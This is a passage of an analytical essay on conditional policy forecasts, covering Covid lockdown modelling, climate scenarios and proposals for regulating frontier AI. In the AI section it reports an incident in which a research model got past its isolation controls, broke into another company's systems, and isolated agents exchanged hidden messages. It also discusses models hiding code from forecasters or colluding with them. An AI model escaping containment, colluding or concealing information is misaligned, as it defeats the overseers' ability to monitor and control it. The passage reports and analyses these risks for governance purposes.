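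The team also modelled only five measures, alone and in combination, and left out mass testing and contact tracing, which South Korea was using. They suggested that testing might become feasible after suppression had brought cases down. The UK had already stopped testing in the community for lack of capacity, so their view was probably realistic by mid-March. A witness at the Inquiry, writing for allAfrica, was surprised by how little anyone there had to say about controlling Covid without lockdowns. The Inquiry concludes that milder restrictions before 16 March might have shortened the lockdown or even made it unnecessary.

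### Ruling out the middle course

The government planned to flatten the curve despite warnings of 500,000 deaths. A minister who believed the worst case could still think that this plan would prevent it. The plan became untenable on 13 March, when modelling indicated that hospitals would be overwhelmed even if the government carried it out. A forecast of what would happen if the government did nothing couldn't have shown this, because nobody was proposing that.

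The case against mitigation was also less sensitive to error than the death tolls, so ministers could reject the plan without knowing whether doing nothing would kill 300,000 people or 700,000. For mitigation to work, voluntary caution would have had to cut peak demand for intensive care by at least another seven-eighths. Even if the virus had killed only 0.25% of the people it infected, the lowest figure the team tried, and demand for intensive care had been lower in the same proportion, mitigation would have needed about twice the available beds.

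This is good evidence that a comparison of policies can lead to more caution, but it's only one case. The estimated number of infections, the figures on hospital beds and the news from Italy all changed within days of each other, and any of them might have persuaded ministers to act without a model. The comparison also favoured caution only because it included suppression. Hallett criticises all four governments for failing to plan for a possible lockdown, and lists planning for multiple scenarios among the lessons. If ministers had used the same model to compare only milder and stricter forms of mitigation, they would have found good reasons to wait.

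## Climate scenarios with and without probabilities

Climate assessments use much the same method as the Imperial team, but over a century instead of two years. Modellers write scenarios of how population, technology and policy might develop, and turn each one into a pathway of greenhouse gas emissions. They run climate models to estimate how much warming each pathway would cause. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, reports 841 runs of a simple climate model for a pathway that roughly continues today's policies. The median warming by 2100 is 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels. Nine in ten runs fall between 2.1°C and 3.7°C, and about 2% reach 4°C or more.

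Those percentages describe how the climate might respond to the emissions, but not how likely the emissions are. In 2000 the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 emissions scenarios and declined to call any of them the most likely. It recommended using scenarios to study systems that are "inherently unpredictable" or poorly understood.

### The dispute in Nature

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected to scenarios without probabilities in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, published in *Nature* in May 2001. He argued that the fight against global warming has to start with an assessment of how likely the warming is, and that if experts gave no probabilities, users would supply their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the IPCC's scenarios, replied that July in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted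 researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. In their view, nobody can assign probabilities to human choices the way scientists do for natural processes.

Schneider's argument depends on the premises that users need the probability of each pathway, that they will invent probabilities if they are not given any, and that experts would estimate them better than users would.

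Whether users need the probabilities depends on what they are deciding. A port authority planning the height of a sea wall can't choose the world's emissions, so it has to judge which pathway the world will follow. A government setting its own emissions policy doesn't need a forecast of its own decision, though it may want a forecast of what everyone else will decide.

Evidence for the second premise appeared in the same month as the reply, when a team of climate modellers who wanted a probability distribution for future warming treated 35 of the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely. This made the answer depend on how many scenarios of each kind the IPCC had written, even though equal weights look neutral. Five more high-emission scenarios would have raised the expected warming without anyone learning anything about the world.

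The premise about experts is the weakest. IPCC (2007), summarising the dispute, reports the argument that experts can use "established techniques" to control bias, but experts can share a bias that no technique removes. Solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) executive summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). If experts had put probabilities on the pathways in 2001, they might well have given too little weight to cheap clean energy. Still, people can correct a stated probability when the evidence changes, unlike one that a user has assumed without noticing.

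One argument against assigning probabilities is that society's future will happen only once, whereas researchers in the natural sciences can repeat an observation many times. The Earth's response to this century's emissions will also happen only once, and climate scientists still put probabilities on it by combining several kinds of evidence. Superforecasters have good records on one-off political events, but those forecasts look months or a few years ahead, and nobody has a record of forecasting emissions 80 years ahead.

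A better argument for publishing no probabilities is that experts disagree about the models themselves (known as deep uncertainty), so any probabilities may overstate what anyone knows. That is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but it supports publishing a wide range, or several experts' conflicting figures, at least as well as it supports publishing none.

People can also react to the probability itself. If governments heard that low emissions were 90% likely, they might relax their efforts to cut them, and the forecast could become self-defeating. This risk matters for anyone advising the governments that control most emissions, but it hardly applies to the port authority, whose sea wall won't change what those governments do. Schneider's argument is therefore stronger for people who must adapt to climate change, while his opponents have the stronger case when advising people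 who can still limit it.

### How the highest pathway became "business as usual"

The IPCC's next generation of scenarios also came without probabilities, but many readers still gave one to the highest scenario, RCP8.5, which researchers published in 2011. RCP stands for Representative Concentration Pathway, and 8.5 is the extra heating by 2100 in watts per square metre. In this pathway, carbon dioxide emissions triple over the century and coal use grows fivefold.

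RCP8.5 was near the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios then available, which assumed no further effort to limit climate change. Its developers meant it as a worst case, but scientific papers and news stories often presented it as "business as usual", which most people would take to mean the most likely future without new policies. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who developed the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

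Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist, and Glen Peters, a climate policy researcher, criticised this use in *Nature* in January 2020. They asked people to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome, since clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had levelled off. In 2017, other researchers had questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. According to Scientific American, Hausfather and Peters also worried that an unreasonable scenario could discourage action by making the goals of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, look less achievable than they are.

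Two well-known climate scientists were unimpressed by the critique. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, adapted its title to call the critique itself misleading, and contrasted its estimate of about 3°C with the 3–5°C usually cited from IPCC projections. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, did not object to dropping the phrase "business as usual" but called the change "just not very substantive".

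The label does affect at least one substantive question: how much climate policy has achieved. Expected warming under current policies is about 1.7°C lower than under RCP8.5, and anyone who takes RCP8.5 as the path the world was on will credit policy and technology with the whole difference. Hausfather and colleagues think the average of the baseline scenarios, about 3.5°C, is a fairer comparison. Measured from there, the improvement is about 0.7°C. Like RCP8.5, the Imperial team's no-measures projection exaggerates the effect of policy when used as the baseline.

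Mann's concern about higher warming also has some support, because lower emissions reduce the chance of extreme warming but don't rule it out. The climate may be more sensitive than expected, or forests and soils may absorb less carbon.

### What "plausible" means in the 2026 scenarios

A new set of seven climate scenarios will inform the IPCC's next assessment. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) call the old top scenario's emissions "implausible" because renewables have become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have been lower. In their new High scenario, governments roll back climate policies and emissions are "as high as plausible". The Medium scenario keeps policies as they stood in 2025. Three low scenarios explore the range of the Paris goals. In the other two,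 emissions start on the high or medium path and governments cut them later.

Preliminary estimates put warming by 2100 at about 3.3°C in the High scenario, with a range of 2.5 to 4.4°C, compared with 2.8°C in the Medium scenario. The two ranges overlap by more than a degree, so moderate emissions with bad luck could lead to more warming than high emissions with good luck.

Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities. They mention recent attempts to estimate the chances of different emissions, but say that such estimates depend on judgements that are "not widely shared across the community". Yet they make judgements of probability themselves when they define "plausible" as having a non-negligible likelihood, expect the extreme scenarios to be less likely than the middle ones, and drop the old top scenario. Their reasons for dropping it concern prices and policies, which are human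 choices. In practice the modellers have accepted part of Schneider's case. A planner can now rule out the old worst case, but cannot tell whether the High scenario has a 2% or a 20% chance.

Their judgement of what is plausible is also conditional on climate change doing no damage to the economy or to society. All seven scenarios assume this because other researchers add the damage later. The assumption matters most in the High scenario, where the damage would be greatest.

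In May 2026 President Trump responded to the change by posting that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Like critics of the Covid projections, he treated a conditional forecast as a failed prediction. But crediting climate policy with averting RCP8.5 would also be a mistake, because that scenario was unlikely from the start. Hausfather and colleagues point out that Trump's administration is rolling back climate policy and keeping coal plants open, much as the High scenario assumes.

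### Warming under policies, pledges and stronger action

UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Report groups its projections by what governments do. The seventeenth edition came out on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) gives the projections for the first three branches below, and UNEP's summary describes the other two.

| What countries do | Warming above pre-industrial levels |
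|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C by 2100 |
| Carry out their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C by 2100 |
| Also reach their net-zero targets | 2.1°C by 2100 |
| Follow UNEP's "below 2°C" pathway | Peak of 1.9°C |
| Cut emissions as fast as UNEP considers feasible | Peak of 1.7–1.8°C, then about 1.5°C by 2100 |

The report also compares pledged cuts with the cuts each pathway requires. If countries fully carried out their pledges, emissions in 2035 would be 11–15% below their 2025 level. The below-2°C pathway requires a cut of 24%, and the fastest pathway requires 45%. The fastest pathway also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, which may not be possible.

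UNEP separates policies from promises, which makes it harder for governments to take credit for cuts they have only announced. By its estimates, existing pledges would lower warming by just 0.2°C, and the next half a degree would have to come from net-zero targets, which mostly lack policies to back them.

The percentages in these reports are still easy to misread. Eos reported from the 2025 edition that the world had a 21% chance of staying below 1.5°C if countries met their pledges and net-zero targets, and was virtually certain to exceed it under current policies. The 21% applies only if countries meet those pledges and targets. If there were a 10% chance of that, and countries otherwise continued current policies, the overall chance of staying below 1.5°C would be 10% × 21%, or about 2%.

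### Have these projections tightened policy?

The outlook improved for several years. In 2015, Climate Action Tracker, a research group that has long published projections in a similar format, expected 3.6°C of warming under the policies then in place. By 2021 its estimate was 2.6°C. The group's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts the figure at 2.7°C and concludes that action has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years". The group attributes the latest small rise mostly to better data, not to weaker policies worldwide.

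Governments received the same kind of projections before and after 2021, so the format alone can't keep policy tightening. Whether it contributed to the earlier fall is unclear. UNEP cites evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but that doesn't show that its reports led governments to adopt them. Hausfather and colleagues think even the Paris Agreement's effect is hard to isolate, because clean energy would have become cheaper anyway, partly thanks to older subsidies in Germany and Japan. The last five years might also have been worse without the annual reports.

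The pledges give a more direct test, since governments prepare them for the negotiations that the reports are meant to inform. In 2025 the head of UNEP said that the latest round would "barely move the needle" on future warming (Tandon and Keating, 2025, *UNEP*). UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 2.3–2.5°C of warming if countries kept their pledges, and a year later the projection was 2.6°C. The Brussels Times attributes the increase to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions. Pledges added since the 2025 report made almost no difference.

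A country may be able to meet its pledge without changing its policies. Rogelj (2026), who contributed to the latest report, notes that the countries on track have typically set targets much weaker than what they would achieve on current trends.

The "emissions gap" can mislead in the same way as a single probability of doom. UNEP now puts the 2035 gap between the pledges and its most ambitious pathway at 16 billion tonnes. Measured against the 1.5°C pathway in the previous year's report, the gap would have been 25 billion. The new figure is smaller because UNEP switched from a target that countries can no longer reach to an easier one, and Rogelj warns that the decrease is not a sign of progress.

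One reason for the weak response may be that no single government can choose any of the branches. China, the largest emitter, produces about 30% of the world's emissions. A finance minister elsewhere who reads that warming will be 2.1°C if every country meets its targets learns little about what their own country's choice would change. These are policy forecasts for the whole world, but no one can carry out a policy for the whole world, so for that minister they are closer to scenario forecasts.

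Adding scenarios can also weaken the pressure to act. In September 2026, UNEP published a separate report on overshoot, in which warming exceeds 1.5°C before falling again. In *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), the research institute Climate Analytics said the report risked encouraging apathy because it contained little about phasing out fossil fuels. A pathway that ends at 1.5°C may reassure readers who overlook the immediate emissions cuts and the 320 billion tonnes of removals it depends on.

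### Adding the chance of each branch

A port authority planning a sea wall needs to know how likely each scenario is, as well as how much warming it would bring. The chance of at least 4°C by 2100 is about 2% in the Medium scenario. For illustration, this example uses invented figures of 15% for the High scenario and zero for the low ones. If the port authority gives High a 10% chance, Medium 60% and the low scenarios 30%, it faces a 2.7% risk of 4°C. If it thinks a rollback of climate policy is more likely and changes those chances to 40%, 50% and 10%, the risk rises to 7%, even though the climate science is the same.

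The same goes for AI and nuclear war. A president deciding whether to propose a treaty mainly needs to know the risk with and without it. A hospital system preparing for an AI-enabled epidemic, or a funder choosing which safety research to support, also needs to know how likely the treaty is. The nuclear survey collected estimates of both the risk and the likelihood of the policies, but most published estimates of AI risk under different plans don't include how likely each plan is.

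Forecasters can publish how likely each policy is separately from the risk under that policy. A reader who distrusts their politics can then substitute other probabilities and keep the scientific estimates of risk. The policy probabilities are also much easier to check, because everyone will know by the early 2030s which countries met their 2030 pledges, long before anyone can measure the warming in 2100.

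## Conditional risk as a rule for halting or releasing AI models

Policymakers are free to ignore forecasts of risk under different policies. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes giving some of these forecasts legal force. AI systems would estimate the chance of a disaster if a company goes ahead with its plans, and a regulator would halt the company if the estimate was too high.

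A government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting systems on top of leading AI models. The systems would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each system would separately estimate the probability of particular disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if a company continued its current and planned work. A high estimate would trigger a pause in developing more advanced models, and people would then audit the company.

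Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market, with five parts:

| Part | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI releases GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, checking who is asking and limiting access |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people |
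| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Place and population | Human deaths anywhere in the world |
| The model's causal role | The disaster would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

This is a policy forecast because OpenAI can decide whether to release a model without safeguards. The dates don't fix exactly how long the public would have GPT-7 before the deadline. It would be 17 months if OpenAI released the model on 1 January 2028, but only 12 if OpenAI released it on the last permitted day.

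The causal test matters if several companies have similar models. Suppose an attacker used GPT-7 but could have got the same help from a rival's model. GPT-7 contributed to the disaster, but the disaster would have happened without it. Abaluck counts a disaster if the model was necessary for it or contributed to it, so OpenAI would have to count this one despite the rival's model.

Abaluck would also end a pause only after the forecast risk if work resumed has stayed low for a fixed period. He doesn't use the current risk because it may be low during a pause only because nobody has released the model. The biology experts estimated epidemic risk at 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them, so a 1% threshold would block a model without safeguards and allow it with them.

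The rule could distort the forecasts it relies on. If forecasters expect a regulator to withdraw any model that starts to look dangerous, they will give a low probability of disaster, and the regulator will see no reason to act. The condition should therefore specify that there is no later intervention. Confounding could also lower the estimate, since a company is more likely to skip safeguards when its own tests look reassuring.

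### Whether AI can forecast rare disasters

Abaluck's evidence on accuracy comes from ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasting. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

People and AI models answered the same questions in July 2024, but no people took part in the 2025–26 rounds. Abaluck links the two periods through two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, which both took part in six rounds in 2025. GPT-4.1 consistently scored about 0.015 better, which lets him put all the scores on one scale. He finds that the best models had improved significantly (p = 0.013) and were roughly level with the median member of the public, but still behind superforecasters. The comparison with people is weaker because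 it relies on one set of questions from 2024 and assumes the later questions were about as hard.

A good Brier score also says little about forecasts of rare events. If an event's true probability is p and the forecast is q, then

Expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the forecast. Suppose a disaster has a 0.1% chance and a forecaster says 1%. The tenfold error adds (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, to the expected score. That is less than a hundredth of the difference between GPT-4.1's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores. But if the threshold for halting a release is 0.5%, the error would halt a release that should have gone ahead.

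Abaluck proposes testing the forecasters on events that happen more often. They would predict release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models and security incidents short of disaster. They might also predict how well a model can persuade people to buy a product, or how much it can speed up the training of other models. Anthropic has reported that its Claude Mythos Preview sped up the training of a small neural network by a factor of about 52, compared with four for a skilled person. Until AI forecasters match superforecasters, Abaluck would supplement their estimates with less frequent human estimates.

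Inside information ought to help with these questions, but Abaluck lists whether it does as an open question. Even a forecaster who predicts benchmark scores perfectly could be wrong about the risk of a biological disaster, because that risk also depends on attackers, laboratories and governments, and a company's research notes contain little about them.

### What companies and models could hide

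A company that fears a pause has a reason to hide evidence that might trigger one. Abaluck proposes regular audits of what the forecasters receive. Companies that conceal evidence would face heavy fines, criminal liability and the loss of permission to train or release models. To protect trade secrets, the forecasters would run in a secure environment and release only their probabilities, plus sealed explanations for the regulator. This secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to judge whether a disputed halt was justified.

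AI models might also hide code from the forecasters or collude with them. Abaluck would use forecasters built on several developers' models, without telling the developers which ones. The forecasters would allow for hidden code in their estimates. He doubts that anyone can prevent such evasion entirely.

An incident in July 2026 shows how much an insider could miss. During a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI research model got past the controls that kept it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate left messages for one another in an internal software store. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model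 could do. Forecasters reading OpenAI's files would therefore have found no monitoring alerts about that model.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announces a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors have a secure workspace on site, but the arrangement is voluntary and gives no regulator the power to halt a release.

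### The missing threshold and the choice of action

Abaluck leaves open how high a forecast must be to trigger a pause. His one example is an extreme case, a risk of extinction above 10% within a year, which would require immediate action. Lower thresholds are harder to set. A 0.1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, which a regulator would have to weigh against the model's possible benefits.

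The regulator also needs a rule for combining risks. Abaluck suggests that it might use the largest single risk. With a 1% threshold, a model with five independent risks of 0.9% would pass, although the chance of at least one disaster would be about 4.4%. Five companies could produce the same total risk by each releasing a model with one 0.9% risk.

Abaluck concedes that his forecasts would show that some action is needed but "do not reveal the right action". Ideally, a regulator would know how each possible rule would change the risk, but he thinks those estimates would depend heavily on the rule's details. The forecasts may be more useful than he suggests for evaluating specific safeguards. His GPT-7 question assumes that OpenAI leaves out enhanced safeguards, and forecasters could answer it again assuming OpenAI includes them. The regulator could then compare two policies, and might find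 that requiring the safeguards works as well as a pause.

### Rules based on what a model can do

AI companies mostly tie their safety rules to capabilities that a model has already shown. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes companies' plans to halt development if a worrying capability appears before they have suitable protections. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can't release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development.

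Rules based on demonstrated capabilities are easier to enforce, because two testers can run the same test and compare results. Abaluck objects that these capabilities may be a poor measure of danger, and that by the time a test detects danger, a model may already have some other dangerous ability that nobody measured.

Events at OpenAI in 2026 support both sides. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and put its largest training run on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that it also moved resources to safety. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold.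 A capability rule therefore helped to slow a leading developer before the capability was certain.

But the Hugging Face break-in also prompted the slowdown, and the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not plan to release. The company's rules had not led it to monitor that model, which is the kind of gap Abaluck worries about.

A rule based on forecasts can fail where a capability rule would work. OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists on a test in April 2025, and a rule tied to that test would have applied at once. At least four months later, the 77 people who forecast the outcome of the laboratory trial with novices gave a median risk of 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic in 2028, so a forecast rule with a 1% threshold would not have applied.

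OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, recommends requiring safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the work is safe, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

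In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the next stage, and that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

Under Abaluck's rule, work continues unless the forecast risk is too high, so missing evidence may help the company, whereas a developer that needs a safety case has to stop if it can't supply that evidence. The drawback of OpenAI's version of the safety case is that OpenAI decides whether its own argument is good enough, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board.

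### When a rival has already released a similar model

Companies can also use conditional forecasts to justify weaker safeguards. If a rival has already released a dangerous model, a second one like it may add little risk.

OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". The company would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

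Each company can be right about how much risk its own release adds, and these figures can still understate how much the companies add together. Suppose the yearly risk of a disaster is 0.2% with no such model available, 1% with one and 1.1% with two. The second company to release adds only 0.1 percentage points. The first company can claim the same if it was sure that the second would release anyway, since the risk without its own model would still have been 1%. Each company calculates that it added 0.1 points, but together they added 0.9.

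OpenAI's clause is narrower than this because it applies only after a rival has released a model, not when OpenAI merely expects a release. The case for using it is strongest if the rival has published its model's weights, because nobody can withdraw them. If the rival has kept its weights private, it could later repair its safeguards, and OpenAI's weakened safeguards might then be the main danger.

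Small adjustments could also add up. Ten that each raised the risk by 0.1 points might all pass OpenAI's check, yet together they would raise it by a full point. Measuring every change against the same starting point would prevent this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does something similar in its threshold for AI that helps to create new biological or chemical weapons. It suggests comparing what a team could do with the model to what it could do if the best AI available were from 2023, so a rival's newer model can't make Anthropic's look harmless.

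Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework includes a broader reservation that the company may make its adoption of the measures depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless adequate protections were in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that in the first version, Anthropic promised to pause if those protections weren't ready in time.

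The third version, from February 2026, replaced that approach. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it does commit to staying in line with them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time, as quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

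Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons, and to publish reports on the risks of its models, so it can't drop safeguards whenever a rival does. But while OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival acts, Anthropic relaxed its earlier promise because of a situation that it says "has not yet arisen", in which one developer pauses and others continue without strong protections.

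### How two cautious companies can start a race

Anthropic's explanation relies on a version of the racing argument. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the policy warns, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Put as a conditional forecast, the argument is that a catastrophe is less likely if we lead than if they lead:

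P(catastrophe | we lead) < P(catastrophe | they lead)

This can be true and still be a poor reason to race. Suppose two companies are equally likely to be the first to build superintelligence. Each trusts itself more than its rival, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 4% if it gets there first and 12% if its rival does, for an average of 8%. A company that races while the other works carefully has a 90% chance of being first. But racing leaves less time for safety work, so each company that races adds 2 percentage points to the risk, whoever wins.

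| Risk by a company's own estimate | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 8% | 13.2% |
| Company races | 6.8% | 12% |

A company that races alone raises its chance of being first by 40 percentage points. That cuts the risk by 40% × (12% − 4%), or 3.2 points, but haste adds 2 points, so the risk falls from 8% to 6.8%. If the rival is racing, joining the race lowers the risk from 13.2% to 12%. Racing therefore looks 1.2 points safer whether or not the rival races.

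Both companies therefore race, and the risk rises from 8% to 12%. Each again has an even chance of being first, so neither has gained any safety by getting ahead, but the danger from their haste remains. An outsider would calculate the same totals whichever company was actually safer.

The result depends on how much risk haste adds and on how much the companies differ in safety. If haste added more than 3.2 points, each company would hold back even by its own estimate. If the true risks were 6% and 10%, the safer company could lower the risk by 1.6 points by racing alone, because it would be more likely to lead, but haste would add 2 points. A company that overrated its own safety would therefore race when it shouldn't.

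The companies would do better to compare 12% with 8%, the risk if both hold back. Neither can bring that about alone, but each could promise to be careful as long as the other is. Anthropic's commitments about its competitors have this form, but they will help only if the companies can check on one another.

OpenAI has also called for shared rules. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, favours limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary by the site ai-today.org, explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of thresholds. The proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it. Without those details, each company could still decide that its rival had broken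 the rules and start racing.

An AI company can take some precautions alone even while its rivals make progress. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It also requires monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing cost of its most capable training runs. But a pause of less than two weeks is weak evidence that a company would accept one lasting months.

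### Forecasting duties in European law

Company frameworks have helped shape regulation. GovAI counts 11 companies that followed Anthropic in adopting one, and describes these frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices, which are still based on the Preparedness Framework, fit the California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

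Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code, published in July 2025, agree to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution.

This duty could give a regulator time to prepare, but it is much weaker than Abaluck's proposal. The company makes the forecast itself, and it forecasts when a model will become more dangerous, not how likely that model is to cause a disaster. A company could predict the date perfectly without estimating how much its planned safeguards would reduce the risk. To compare the options, the regulator would need a separate probability of serious harm for releasing the model with those safeguards, releasing it without them, and holding it back.

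## Do conditional forecasts make decision-makers more cautious?

Suppose a regulator did have a separate probability of harm for each option. People who favour policy forecasts expect that regulator to choose more carefully than one who has only a headline probability. Their argument has four premises:

1. Forecasters can estimate the risk under each policy accurately enough to rank the options.
2. Decision-makers receive these forecasts and use them.
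3. People who see that an action lowers a risk are more likely to take it, whereas a bare probability leads them to give up or dismiss the warning.
4. The forecasts favour the cautious option.

Even if the earlier premises hold, policy forecasts will make governments more cautious only where the forecasters expect caution to reduce the risk substantially. Forecaster B in the first section put the risk at 16% under light rules and 14% under strict ones, and a government that trusted B could reasonably keep the light rules. The racing argument is also a conditional forecast, and it favours speed.

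### Are the forecasts accurate enough?

The best-known criticism of AI catastrophe forecasts is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

- **Past cases.** Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Nothing similar enough to extinction from AI has ever happened.
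- **A model of how the event comes about.** Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. The risk from AI depends on inventions and governments, which nobody can model in that way.
- **The forecaster's record.** Someone who is good at forecasting elections may have no skill at forecasting extinction, and nobody can collect a record on extinction itself.

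After months of debate in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters still disagreed widely about the risk of human extinction by 2100. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it below 0.12%.

A good Brier score on other questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters, as the section on halting AI models explains. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who reports the true probability of every event with one who does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates tiny risks. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would have the better Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, which Metaculus uses, it would take about a hundred million.

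Under the logarithmic score, anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens incurs an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts are also biased upward because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high p(doom) signals commitment to the cause in some circles.

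They also argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, and that better forecasting alone wouldn't provide one. If it banned the open release of AI models, for example, it would have to justify the loss to the people who benefit from them, and a 3% estimate from experienced forecasters would be a poor justification.

Some forecasters have replied that avoiding numbers doesn't remove the guesswork. Officials who call a risk "negligible" are also acting on a probability, but nobody can tell which one. A reader of the essay asks whether the uncertainty could support either side. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make a policy forecast without a number when they reject restrictions on AI development as "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk).

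### Whether relative effects escape the objection

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that policymakers need to know what effect a proposed measure would have, which p(doom) doesn't measure. If astronomers spotted a large asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure a space mission would divert it, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason. Forecasters can avoid this confusion for asteroids by estimating the risk if nobody responds. The reader thinks AI has no such baseline, because companies always do some work to make their products controllable, and concludes that probabilities are useless for AI risk.

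That conclusion is too strong. A policy forecast needs two well-described alternatives, such as compulsory licences for large training runs by the end of 2028 and no such licences. Both alternatives would include ordinary commercial safety work, so the forecast doesn't require a world without any.

Some errors that would make a single probability of doom badly wrong don't affect estimates of a policy's relative effect. If a forecaster exaggerates the risk tenfold under every policy, giving 20% and 10% where the truth is 2% and 1%, the relative risk of 0.5 is still correct. But an error in the forecast for only one policy does distort the relative risk. A forecaster who joined the field out of fear and has a favourite remedy may exaggerate both the danger without the remedy and how much the remedy would help.

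Forecasts of relative effects can be badly wrong even for outcomes less remote than extinction. In the laboratory trial with novices, the success rate did not double as expected. That trial had a control group to test the forecast against, but nobody has a comparable check on forecasts of how a treaty would change the risk of AI takeover.

A government also has to decide whether the best-ranked policy is worth its cost, and for that the level of risk matters. If a policy costs C, removes a share r of the risk, and a catastrophe would cost L, then the policy is worth adopting when the risk p without it satisfies

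p > C / (r × L)

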